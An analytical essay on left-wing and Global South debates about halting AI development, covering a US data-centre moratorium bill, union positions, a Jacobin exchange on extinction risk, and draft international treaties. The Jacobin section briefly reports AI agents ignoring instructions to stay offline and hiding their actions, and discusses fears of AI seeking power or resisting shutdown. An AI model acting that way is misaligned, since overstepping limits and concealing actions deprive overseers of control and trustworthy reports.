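Sanders's first concern about AI was jobs. In October 2025 his staff on the Senate labour committee used ChatGPT to estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. That method makes the figure weak evidence about the labour market.

The same month, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. It listed economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties before extinction, so people could sign it without putting extinction first. Its left-of-centre signatories included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Neither is a socialist, and Steve Bannon also signed, so the statement is better evidence of a broad coalition than of a shift on the socialist left.

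In December 2025 Sanders turned to data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. *Sanders Champions Those Fighting Back Against Water-Sucking, Energy-Draining, Cost-Boosting Data Centers* (Conley, 2025) reports that he urged local opponents to keep up the pressure on politicians. Within a week he called for a national moratorium on data centre construction. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) says he was the first member of Congress to do so. In a video quoted in Hot Air's *Socialists Are the New Luddites* (2025), he argued that the billionaires behind AI wanted "even more wealth and more power".

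Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored it in the House. The bill would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without adequate AI laws, according to the forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee.

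By then Sanders had adopted much of the safety advocates' case. The bill's findings open with experts' warnings of catastrophe and cite both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, also quotes the labs' leaders. Demis Hassabis had said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too, and Dario Amodei had said he favoured trying to slow down on a similar condition. Sanders was in effect offering American labs the mutual restraint their leaders said they wanted, but by law instead of by agreement.

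### What a halt on data centres would do to the race

A construction ban would be easier to monitor than a ban on dangerous traits because data centres are very large and hard to hide. It would bind every lab in the country at once, so none would need to trust its rivals. In *The Data Center Revolt*, Flanders (2026) estimates that America has about 5,400 data centres and expects the number to grow by almost half by 2030, so a moratorium could stop up to about 2,700 new ones.

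The ban would slow AI less than that figure suggests. Existing data centres would keep running, and a lab could shift some of their capacity from serving customers to training. Better training methods would still get more out of the same chips. Companies could also build abroad, at least where export rules allowed.

The larger problem is that the moratorium could protect the leading firms. Suppose a cloud giant owns 60 units of computing power, a challenger owns 5, and each plans to build 30 more. If both build, the giant goes from having 12 times as much computing power as the challenger to having about 2.6 times as much. A moratorium would keep the ratio at 12 and let the giant charge more to rent out its computing power. Antimonopoly critics usually object to rules with this effect.

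The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a related complaint in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, published on Schneier on Security. They argue that the focus on data centres obscures the growth of corporate power, and that organisers should campaign against corporate power directly.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. This is strong evidence that data centres are unpopular with the people asked to live near them. It is much weaker evidence of how they view superintelligence, because opponents mostly talked about utility bills, water and air pollution, according to the news site Capital B. A local vote also does little to slow a lab, because the lab can build in the next county.

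### Where unions stand

Unions have mostly asked for a say in how employers use AI rather than a halt to its development. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, published an agenda in October 2025 that called for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work and a role for workers in research and development. The Writers Guild of America had already won a limit through bargaining in 2023, when a 148-day strike led to a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI.

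Some unions have also backed rules meant to prevent AI catastrophes. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) recalls the odd alliance of Elon Musk and the Service Employees International Union in support of California's SB 1047, which Nancy Pelosi and the investor Marc Andreessen opposed. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut those models down. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported it, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

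Other unions have reasons to want AI to grow. Construction unions have generally welcomed data centres, because their members build them. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. A moratorium on data centres therefore splits the labour movement more than a ban on superintelligence does, because some union members would immediately lose work.

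### Four reasons for stopping

Sanders tends to give all his reasons together. PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction* quotes one sentence in which he said AI would affect the economy, democracy, privacy, the environment and "even our very survival". These are separate problems, and a measure that helps with one may not help with another.

| Reason | Do safety advocates share it? | Effect of pausing frontier models | Effect of halting data centres |
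|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | Yes, it is their main reason | Delays more dangerous models | Slows training somewhat |
| Lost jobs | Many do, as a lesser concern | Protects only jobs that today's models cannot do | Limits how widely employers can use AI |
| Corporate power | Some do | May preserve the current leaders | May help the owners of existing centres |
| Energy, water and bills | Few give it as a reason to pause | Existing centres keep running | Stops new demand |

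A pause on frontier models directly addresses the fear of extinction, while a construction ban does most for people worried about water and electricity. Neither does much about corporate power, the main concern of antimonopoly critics. The AI Now Institute wants the fight over AI to focus on that power, and complains that the best-known stories about AI risk have obscured how the industry's incentives hurt working families.

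Left critics point out that Amodei's call for pacing suits Anthropic, and Sanders's proposal may likewise suit him politically. New Statesman (2026) describes technology billionaires as politically rewarding targets for him, and Casar has urged Democrats to become "AI populists". Attacking the industry is clearly good politics after the November votes. These benefits do not show that either Amodei or Sanders is insincere or that his proposal would fail.

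### The argument in Jacobin

In September 2026 the socialist magazine Jacobin published four articles that disagreed about whether the left should take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Most followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a young Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, agreed with him and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

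In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the British socialist Richard Seymour calls such warnings criti-hype, meaning that they advertise the technology. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but argues that stories of extinction depend on a confusion about goals. Researchers say that a model has a goal because this helps them predict its output, just as someone might say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. The stories then treat the goal as a real cause inside the machine that can lead it to seek power or resist being switched off. Seymour thinks a language model cannot have such goals because it is a fixed function with no inner life and no persistence over time.

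Seymour also explains why people would build something they fear. They believe that if conscientious developers hold back, worse ones will build it first, so they treat the risk as a reason to build it. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google's DeepMind in 2015.

Leigh Phillips's article in Jacobin appeared the next day, though it answers a post in which Seymour had called AI risk "100 percent bullshit". Phillips admits that earlier fears of doom, such as the millennium bug or a particle accelerator creating a black hole, came to nothing. But he argues that the lesson of the boy who cried wolf is that wolves are real, and that people must be willing to change their minds when the facts change. His main new fact is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents ignored instructions to stay off the internet and tried to hide their actions.

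Phillips is more convincing on this part of the argument. An agent can do the same damage whether or not its goal is real in Seymour's sense, and a similar reply applies to Bender's point about meaning. Seymour's point about persistence is also truer of a single answer from a model than of agents, which can keep notes, pass messages and work towards a result for hours. A theory of what goals are therefore cannot rule out extinction, though none of this shows that extinction is likely.

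Seymour's account of why the labs keep building is stronger, and safety advocates could accept most of it. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it dropped its promise to pause. A ban would remove that excuse for every lab it covered. It would also partly test the sales-pitch theory, since a company that profits from fear should welcome alarming headlines but oppose a ban. Amodei does oppose a halt, which fits the theory, but he would also oppose one if he sincerely believed that authoritarian states would pull ahead. The endorsements of the Act by lab employees fit the theory badly, because the Act threatens their jobs.

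A week later, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic called the debate largely beside the point. He says AI is already dangerous because it makes mistakes and people trust it anyway, though he does not dismiss the threat of rogue agents. In his most striking case, reported by CNN, a military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely stated that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and planes had taken off before officials realised the report was wrong.

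That incident could have started a war between two nuclear powers, which makes it hard to separate present harms neatly from catastrophic ones. But a ban on superintelligence would not have prevented it, because the chatbot was already in use and failed because it was not capable enough, rather than because it was too powerful. Preventing it would have required rules on how the military uses AI and checks its output. Marcetic's article therefore makes a good case for doing more than pausing, but gives little reason to reject a pause.

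Garrison Lovely offers a way to join the two sides. He wrote a Jacobin cover story on AI and capitalism in 2024, and the magazine's "Doomerism" article reviews his 2026 book, *Obsolete*. Lovely divides the debate into worriers who fear advanced AI, accelerationists who want it quickly, and critics who doubt that it is coming. He calls himself a "reformer" and argues that competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability cause both today's harms and future catastrophes. He also describes human-level AI as a machine that produces labour itself, which would free owners from their dependence on workers. On this account, people who fear losing their jobs and people who fear losing control of AI are objecting to the same project.

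The race between labs is a plausible shared cause where companies rush out a product, as with the chatbots that have encouraged teenagers to kill themselves. It explains the case of the Chinese ship less well, because the analyst's misplaced trust mattered at least as much. But Lovely's argument, unlike Seymour's and Marcetic's, gives socialists a reason to support a pause even if they think extinction is unlikely.

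Other left-wing writers were just as divided. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation, while Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) warned that talk of apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, does not believe that AI will exterminate humanity, but thinks the fear may help the movement against big technology companies.

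### What the supported proposals have in common

The ban, the data-centre moratorium and SB 1047 all give the final decision to a public authority, and the leading labs wrote none of them. The proposals that critics on the left attacked, such as the White House accord and the request for an antitrust exemption, let the companies make most of the important decisions. The measures that drew support on the left also forbid something or carry real penalties, so they do not depend on the labs' good faith.

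The left supports the moratorium and the ban even though neither is free of the three objections. The moratorium could entrench the owners of existing data centres, and the ban would create the kind of licensing system that critics distrusted when Sam Altman proposed it. Few on the left have made much of these problems. They seem to care a great deal about who proposes a rule and who will run it, which is reasonable when the details are still open, but it can lead them to overlook a bad side effect in an ally's bill.

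Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and Decca Muldowney are a clear exception to the pattern. The Sanders-Casar bill is public, binding and unwelcome to the labs, but a week before its introduction the three mocked "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions" in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026) and complained that policymakers who should know better were falling for Big Tech's story. They objected to the reason for acting, because they think fear of an all-powerful AI flatters the companies even when a politician uses it against them. Public control is therefore not enough to win over critics who reject the premise. A bill based on jobs, surveillance and data-centre costs might do better with them, but those grounds would give less reason to forbid superintelligence.

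Hanley and Rao are an exception in the other direction. They would accept safety talks between the labs as a stopgap, without any new law. They differ from Sanders mainly on what to tolerate in the meantime.

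## International agreements and objections from the Global South

The Sanders-Casar ban would apply only in the United States, so labs elsewhere could use the time to catch up. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and a lab in another country might catch up a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese pause. The four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their paper contains a complete draft treaty meant to cover every country.

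Most countries have no frontier lab to restrain, so decolonial critics care about who writes an international agreement and what the other countries get for signing it.

### Four designs

Summit declarations are the loosest design. Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023.

| Summit | Endorsed by | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | A warning that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm |
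| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Plans for shared risk thresholds, alongside the companies' promises |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 signatories, without the US or UK | Principles for open, inclusive and ethical AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Voluntary principles on access, trust and cooperation |

The number of endorsers has tripled, but the declarations have moved away from catastrophic risk, and the most widely endorsed one, from New Delhi, requires the least restraint. The New Delhi summit was the first in the series to be held in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). India shifted attention to economic growth, inclusion and sustainability, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*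 describes the resulting principles as voluntary.

A second design is an inspection agency. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also supported the idea. Inspectors could give each government more confidence that the others were complying with an agreement, but governments would first have to reach one and decide how to punish violations. The IAEA refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

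One possible international agreement is a treaty limiting large training runs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and his co-authors have since developed the idea in much more detail.

The fourth design is a club of democracies that keeps its lead in AI, as Dario Amodei proposed in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Its members would control the supply of chips, gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with other countries that supported their strategy. The club would thus require allegiance in return for access, rather than the restraint that a treaty would require. It would also give outsiders a reason to speed up, since they could not be sure that the members wanted their lead only for defence.

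### Who may train, inspect and punish under one draft

Scher and colleagues limit training by the number of calculations it takes.

| Calculations | Who may train |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Anyone, without permission |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only developers with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Nobody, apart from approved exceptions such as medical AI |

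Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do 10²² calculations in a week, 10²³ in about ten weeks and 10²⁴ in about two years. Anyone who owned a larger cluster would have to keep it in a declared, monitored facility. The cap is low by frontier standards. The treaty would have forbidden DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, because training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations.

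A technical body would track chips from the factory to the data centre and check how their owners used them. It would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, which would also run their own checks. An Executive Council, at first made up of only those two countries, would oversee the body. Any country could request a surprise inspection, but the Council would have to agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself.

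Countries could punish anyone who tried to build superintelligence, including governments that had never signed the agreement. They would normally begin with trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans, or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb data centres. A government could act first on credible evidence and have the Council review its action afterwards.

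The United States and China would formally be liable too, but each could veto a Council ruling against itself, and hardly any other country could safely attack either of them. They might still deter each other, which matters most to Scher and colleagues because no treaty can work without both. But a government in Nairobi or Brasília would notice that the paper's precedents for using force are attacks on Iran and Iraq.

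### Exclusion from drafting

The researcher Marie-Therese Png made an early version of the complaint about drafting in *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022). She argued that institutions in rich countries dominate AI governance, and she saw three roles for people from the Global South: challenging mechanisms that exclude them, interpreting risks in light of local conditions and history, and supplying alternative ways to govern. She also warned of a "paradox of participation", in which people are included in governance while the structures that harm them stay the same.

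Chinasa Okolo, a computer scientist who writes on AI policy in Africa, argued for more inclusive governance in *AI in the Global South* (Brookings, 2023). Such governance requires countries to have the expertise and institutions to make their own rules, as well as invitations to meetings organized by others.

The record supports the Global South's objections. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. Only three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, endorsed the Bletchley declaration.

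Scher and colleagues defend their two-member Council as reflecting "underlying geopolitical realities". They expect it may later admit states with significant power or special leverage over AI development. On that basis, Malaysia, which packages and tests roughly an eighth of the world's chips, would have a better claim to a seat than Ethiopia, although a loss of control over AI would endanger both. Png's paradox also applies to the review conferences, which every member could attend even though only the Council could amend the treaty.

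### A freeze that keeps today's ranking

The economist Ha-Joon Chang argued in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002) that rich countries had used tariffs and subsidies to develop, then pressed poor countries not to do the same. A treaty capping AI training is open to the same objection. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ calculations each. The treaty would let the owners of these models keep using them, but would prevent countries without such a model from building one.

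The rules on research would be even harder on latecomers. The draft restricts work that would greatly reduce the computing power needed to train a general-purpose model, as well as the design of more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for these limits, because the computation needed for a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year, and three more years at that rate would make a fixed cap 27 times looser. But methods that need less computing power are the most plausible way for a country with few chips to catch up.

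The charge is weaker if a country mainly wants useful AI. Boechat (2026) reports in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* that a UN scientific panel has advised governments to adapt existing models for farming, health care, education and public services. The treaty permits much of this work. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per model parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Adapting a model with 70 billion parameters to Yoruba or Amharic, using 10 billion tokens, would take about 4.2 × 10²¹ calculations. A country could do this on the sixteen chips in three days without needing permission.

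The leading countries would also lose the most from the freeze, because they would have to stop work already under way. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. The gap between states might therefore narrow in some respects, although the leading countries would still run the treaty.

### Chip controls as tiers of access

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced AI chips. It let 18 close partners, none of them in Africa or Latin America, buy the chips almost freely. Most other countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya, faced a national limit of about 50,000 leading chips over three years, with some exceptions, and rivals such as China could buy hardly any. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before most of it had taken effect.

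Scher and colleagues also create tiers. Normally, members could buy chips and outsiders could not. Members that wanted chipmaking equipment would need unanimous approval from the Council, which would consider whether they might leave the treaty or divert the equipment. This is fairer than the Biden rule in one respect, since a country could enter the middle tier by accepting the same limits as everyone else instead of waiting for Washington to choose it. However, a country that left would have to surrender or disable its larger chip clusters.

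American left-wingers have also proposed tiers. Under the export restrictions in the data-centre bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a country's access to advanced chips would depend on whether the United States judged its AI laws adequate. The Biden rule similarly made access depend on an American decision.

### Data workers, minerals and local harms

Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, argues in *The New Empire of AI* (2024) that AI is deepening global inequality along colonial lines, with African countries supplying labour, minerals and data while most of the wealth and power goes elsewhere. Slowing frontier AI development would leave that arrangement in place.

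In May 2024, 97 data labellers and content moderators in Nairobi wrote to President Biden that their working conditions amounted to "modern day slavery". They asked for US trade talks with Kenya to include protections for workers like them. Their letter shows that an international agreement can be a suitable place for labour standards, although an agreement about superintelligence may not be.

Safety advocates can reasonably reply that a treaty against one danger need not solve every other problem, and that a longer one would be harder to agree on. But leaving out the supply chain carries a risk that is familiar from nuclear history. The historian Gabrielle Hecht showed in *Being Nuclear* (2012) that officials often did not count African uranium mines as nuclear workplaces, which helped to leave miners without proper protection from radiation. Inspectors who track a chip from the factory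 onward could likewise ignore the mine that supplied its metals.

Giving Global South governments more votes might not help the workers much either. At a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, submitted a statement that did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Uruguay's statement did refer to human rights law. Png and Adams ask for more than a transfer of power from one set of governments to another.

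### The nuclear bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear materials. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries that have it promise to help them get it. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep their arsenals but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

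India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its negotiator V. C. Trivedi said in 1967 that countries like his could tolerate an apartheid in weapons but not in the peaceful use of atomic energy. By 1998, when India carried out its second round of nuclear tests, the objection had extended to weapons. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, argued in the Foreign Affairs article "Against Nuclear Apartheid" that the treaty permanently allowed five countries to have nuclear weapons while banning them for everyone else.

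The charge is strong. The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have cut their stockpiles a great deal since the Cold War, but they still hold more than 11,000 warheads. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty, yet in 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to trade with it, giving it much of what the treaty was supposed to reserve for members. A government could conclude that it would gain more by becoming powerful than by signing.

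The treaty also worked better than its critics expected. It has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. Many countries evidently preferred an unequal treaty to having neighbours with nuclear weapons.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways, some of which favour an AI treaty. Nobody would be allowed to keep a superintelligence under the Scher draft, so no countries would have the special legal status that the five nuclear powers have. A nuclear arsenal can also protect its owner, whereas an AI system that nobody can control would threaten the country that built it.

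Other differences make an AI treaty harder. A thief can copy a model's weights in minutes, which is impossible with a stockpile of uranium. The same AI model can help a doctor or a hacker, whereas civilian reactors and bombs need different grades of fuel. Officials would have to revise a limit on training calculations as training methods improved, while the nuclear treaty could keep its central definition for decades.

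*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. This claim is most plausible for training, which needs thousands of specialised chips. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought inspectors could concentrate on training because existing models did not obviously speed up progress towards superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic a year later make that view hard to maintain. A treaty signed now would also have to control how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues admitted would take more invasive measures.

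### Whether restraint would buy access or votes

Safety advocates' main reply to the charge of inequality is that an uncontrolled system would endanger every country, including those with no part in building it. In a version of the earlier payoff table, suppose two powers each get 4 if both hold back, and one that races alone gets 6 unless it loses control. If it does, every country loses 20, including a third country that has no lab and gets nothing from the race.

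| Chance of losing control | Value of racing alone to the power | Value to the third country |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7 | −1 |
| 10% | 3.4 | −2 |

At a 5% chance of extinction, a selfish power would race, because racing is worth 4.7 to it and holding back is worth 4. At 10%, roughly the chance that Scher and colleagues say many experts accept, it would hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The third country loses from a race at any level of risk, unless it expects to share in benefits such as new medicines.

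The example supports both sides. Countries without labs have the most to gain from a binding limit, as safety advocates argue. They also have the strongest reason to insist on a vote, because they would accept less risk than the major powers would.

A treaty could offer them access and votes in return for their restraint. The existing designs do this only in part:

| Design | Restraint on the leaders | Access for others | Votes for others |
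|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A duty to negotiate disarmament | A promise of help with peaceful technology | Most seats on the IAEA's 35-member board are elected |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | An immediate halt at the frontier | Permission to buy and use monitored chips | None, unless the Council admits them |
| Amodei's club | None | A share of the benefits for supporters | None described |
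| New Delhi declaration | None | Voluntary principles | No body to vote in |

Scher and colleagues demand far more restraint from the leading powers than the nuclear treaty does. But in return for their own restraint, other countries mostly get permission to keep buying what they can already buy. The draft does not require anyone to supply chips, money or training. Council members would pay the central body's regular budget, so poorer countries would not have to. In sketching how a treaty might develop, Scher and colleagues also mention pooled resources that all countries could use. Both are useful beginnings, but a government could not rely on them.

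The draft gives most members less say over amendments than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which it is modeled. An amendment to that treaty needs a majority of the members and binds only those that ratify it. Under the draft, the United States and China could change every member's obligations by agreeing with each other.

Safety advocates could improve the bargain without loosening the limit on training. They could reserve a share of monitored computing power for countries without labs and add elected members to the Council. Elected members should probably not have individual vetoes, since one country could then block an urgent inspection. The two powers might refuse even these changes, but they would need other countries' help to find hidden chips.

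### The United Nations and Shanghai in late 2026

The UN now has two AI bodies in which every region has a place. Neither can restrain a lab.

The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American objections. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. When the panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). By September the panel was warning that existing safeguards were "unravelling".

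It has also studied who benefits from AI. Between April and June 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South, and models performed much worse in many African languages than in English or French. A body that studies both catastrophe and access could supply evidence for a treaty that dealt with both. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that this is difficult because governments need assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible.

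The second body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and drew more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries. EJIL: Talk! reports that participants disagreed about human rights and offered little on how to stop AI from threatening peace. Of the recurring themes, only access to the technology seemed likely to produce commitments. New co-chairs are preparing the next session, in New York in May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

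China has set up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. Guterres attended and said that every nation needed a seat at the table.

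Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founding agreement commits members to joint contribution and shared benefit, and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims do not limit training. The organisation may give its members more of a voice than a two-power Council would, but its headquarters are in a country with its own frontier labs. Members could end up in a Chinese version of Amodei's club, receiving access in return for support.

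In September a smaller group of governments moved closer to binding rules. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They sought mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The next day Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). Trump's refusal rules out the Scher treaty for now, because that treaty cannot begin without the United States.

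A declaration in Paris on 9 November relied on pledges by governments and AI companies to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). It also calls for AI that is "widely available to all" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

### Support for binding limits in the Global South

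Many people in the Global South want firm limits on dangerous AI. In September 2025, Ressa launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in a speech at the UN. It urged governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, signed it. Governments had reached no such agreement by early December.

Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan legal scholar, and his co-authors answered the doubters in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), arguing that advanced systems could seriously affect countries that do not build them and that those countries should take part in governing them. This differs from Adams's emphasis on present inequality, but the two are compatible, because a government with little money for cyber defence or public health would have more trouble than a rich one coping with an AI-assisted attack.

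Governments have acted on similar reasoning about weapons. In February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2017, 122 countries, most of them in the Global South, voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone. This is good evidence that they objected to the inequality of the older nuclear treaty, not to limits as such. But none of the nuclear powers joined the ban, and an AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same weakness.

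Countries without labs can apply one form of pressure without either power's consent. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to shut its market to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A small country acting alone would mostly hurt its own users. A bloc that included India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria would cover more than two billion people, enough that losing their business would matter to a lab. But the members would have to go without some of the access they have been demanding, and a lab could still train a more dangerous model for use in its own country.
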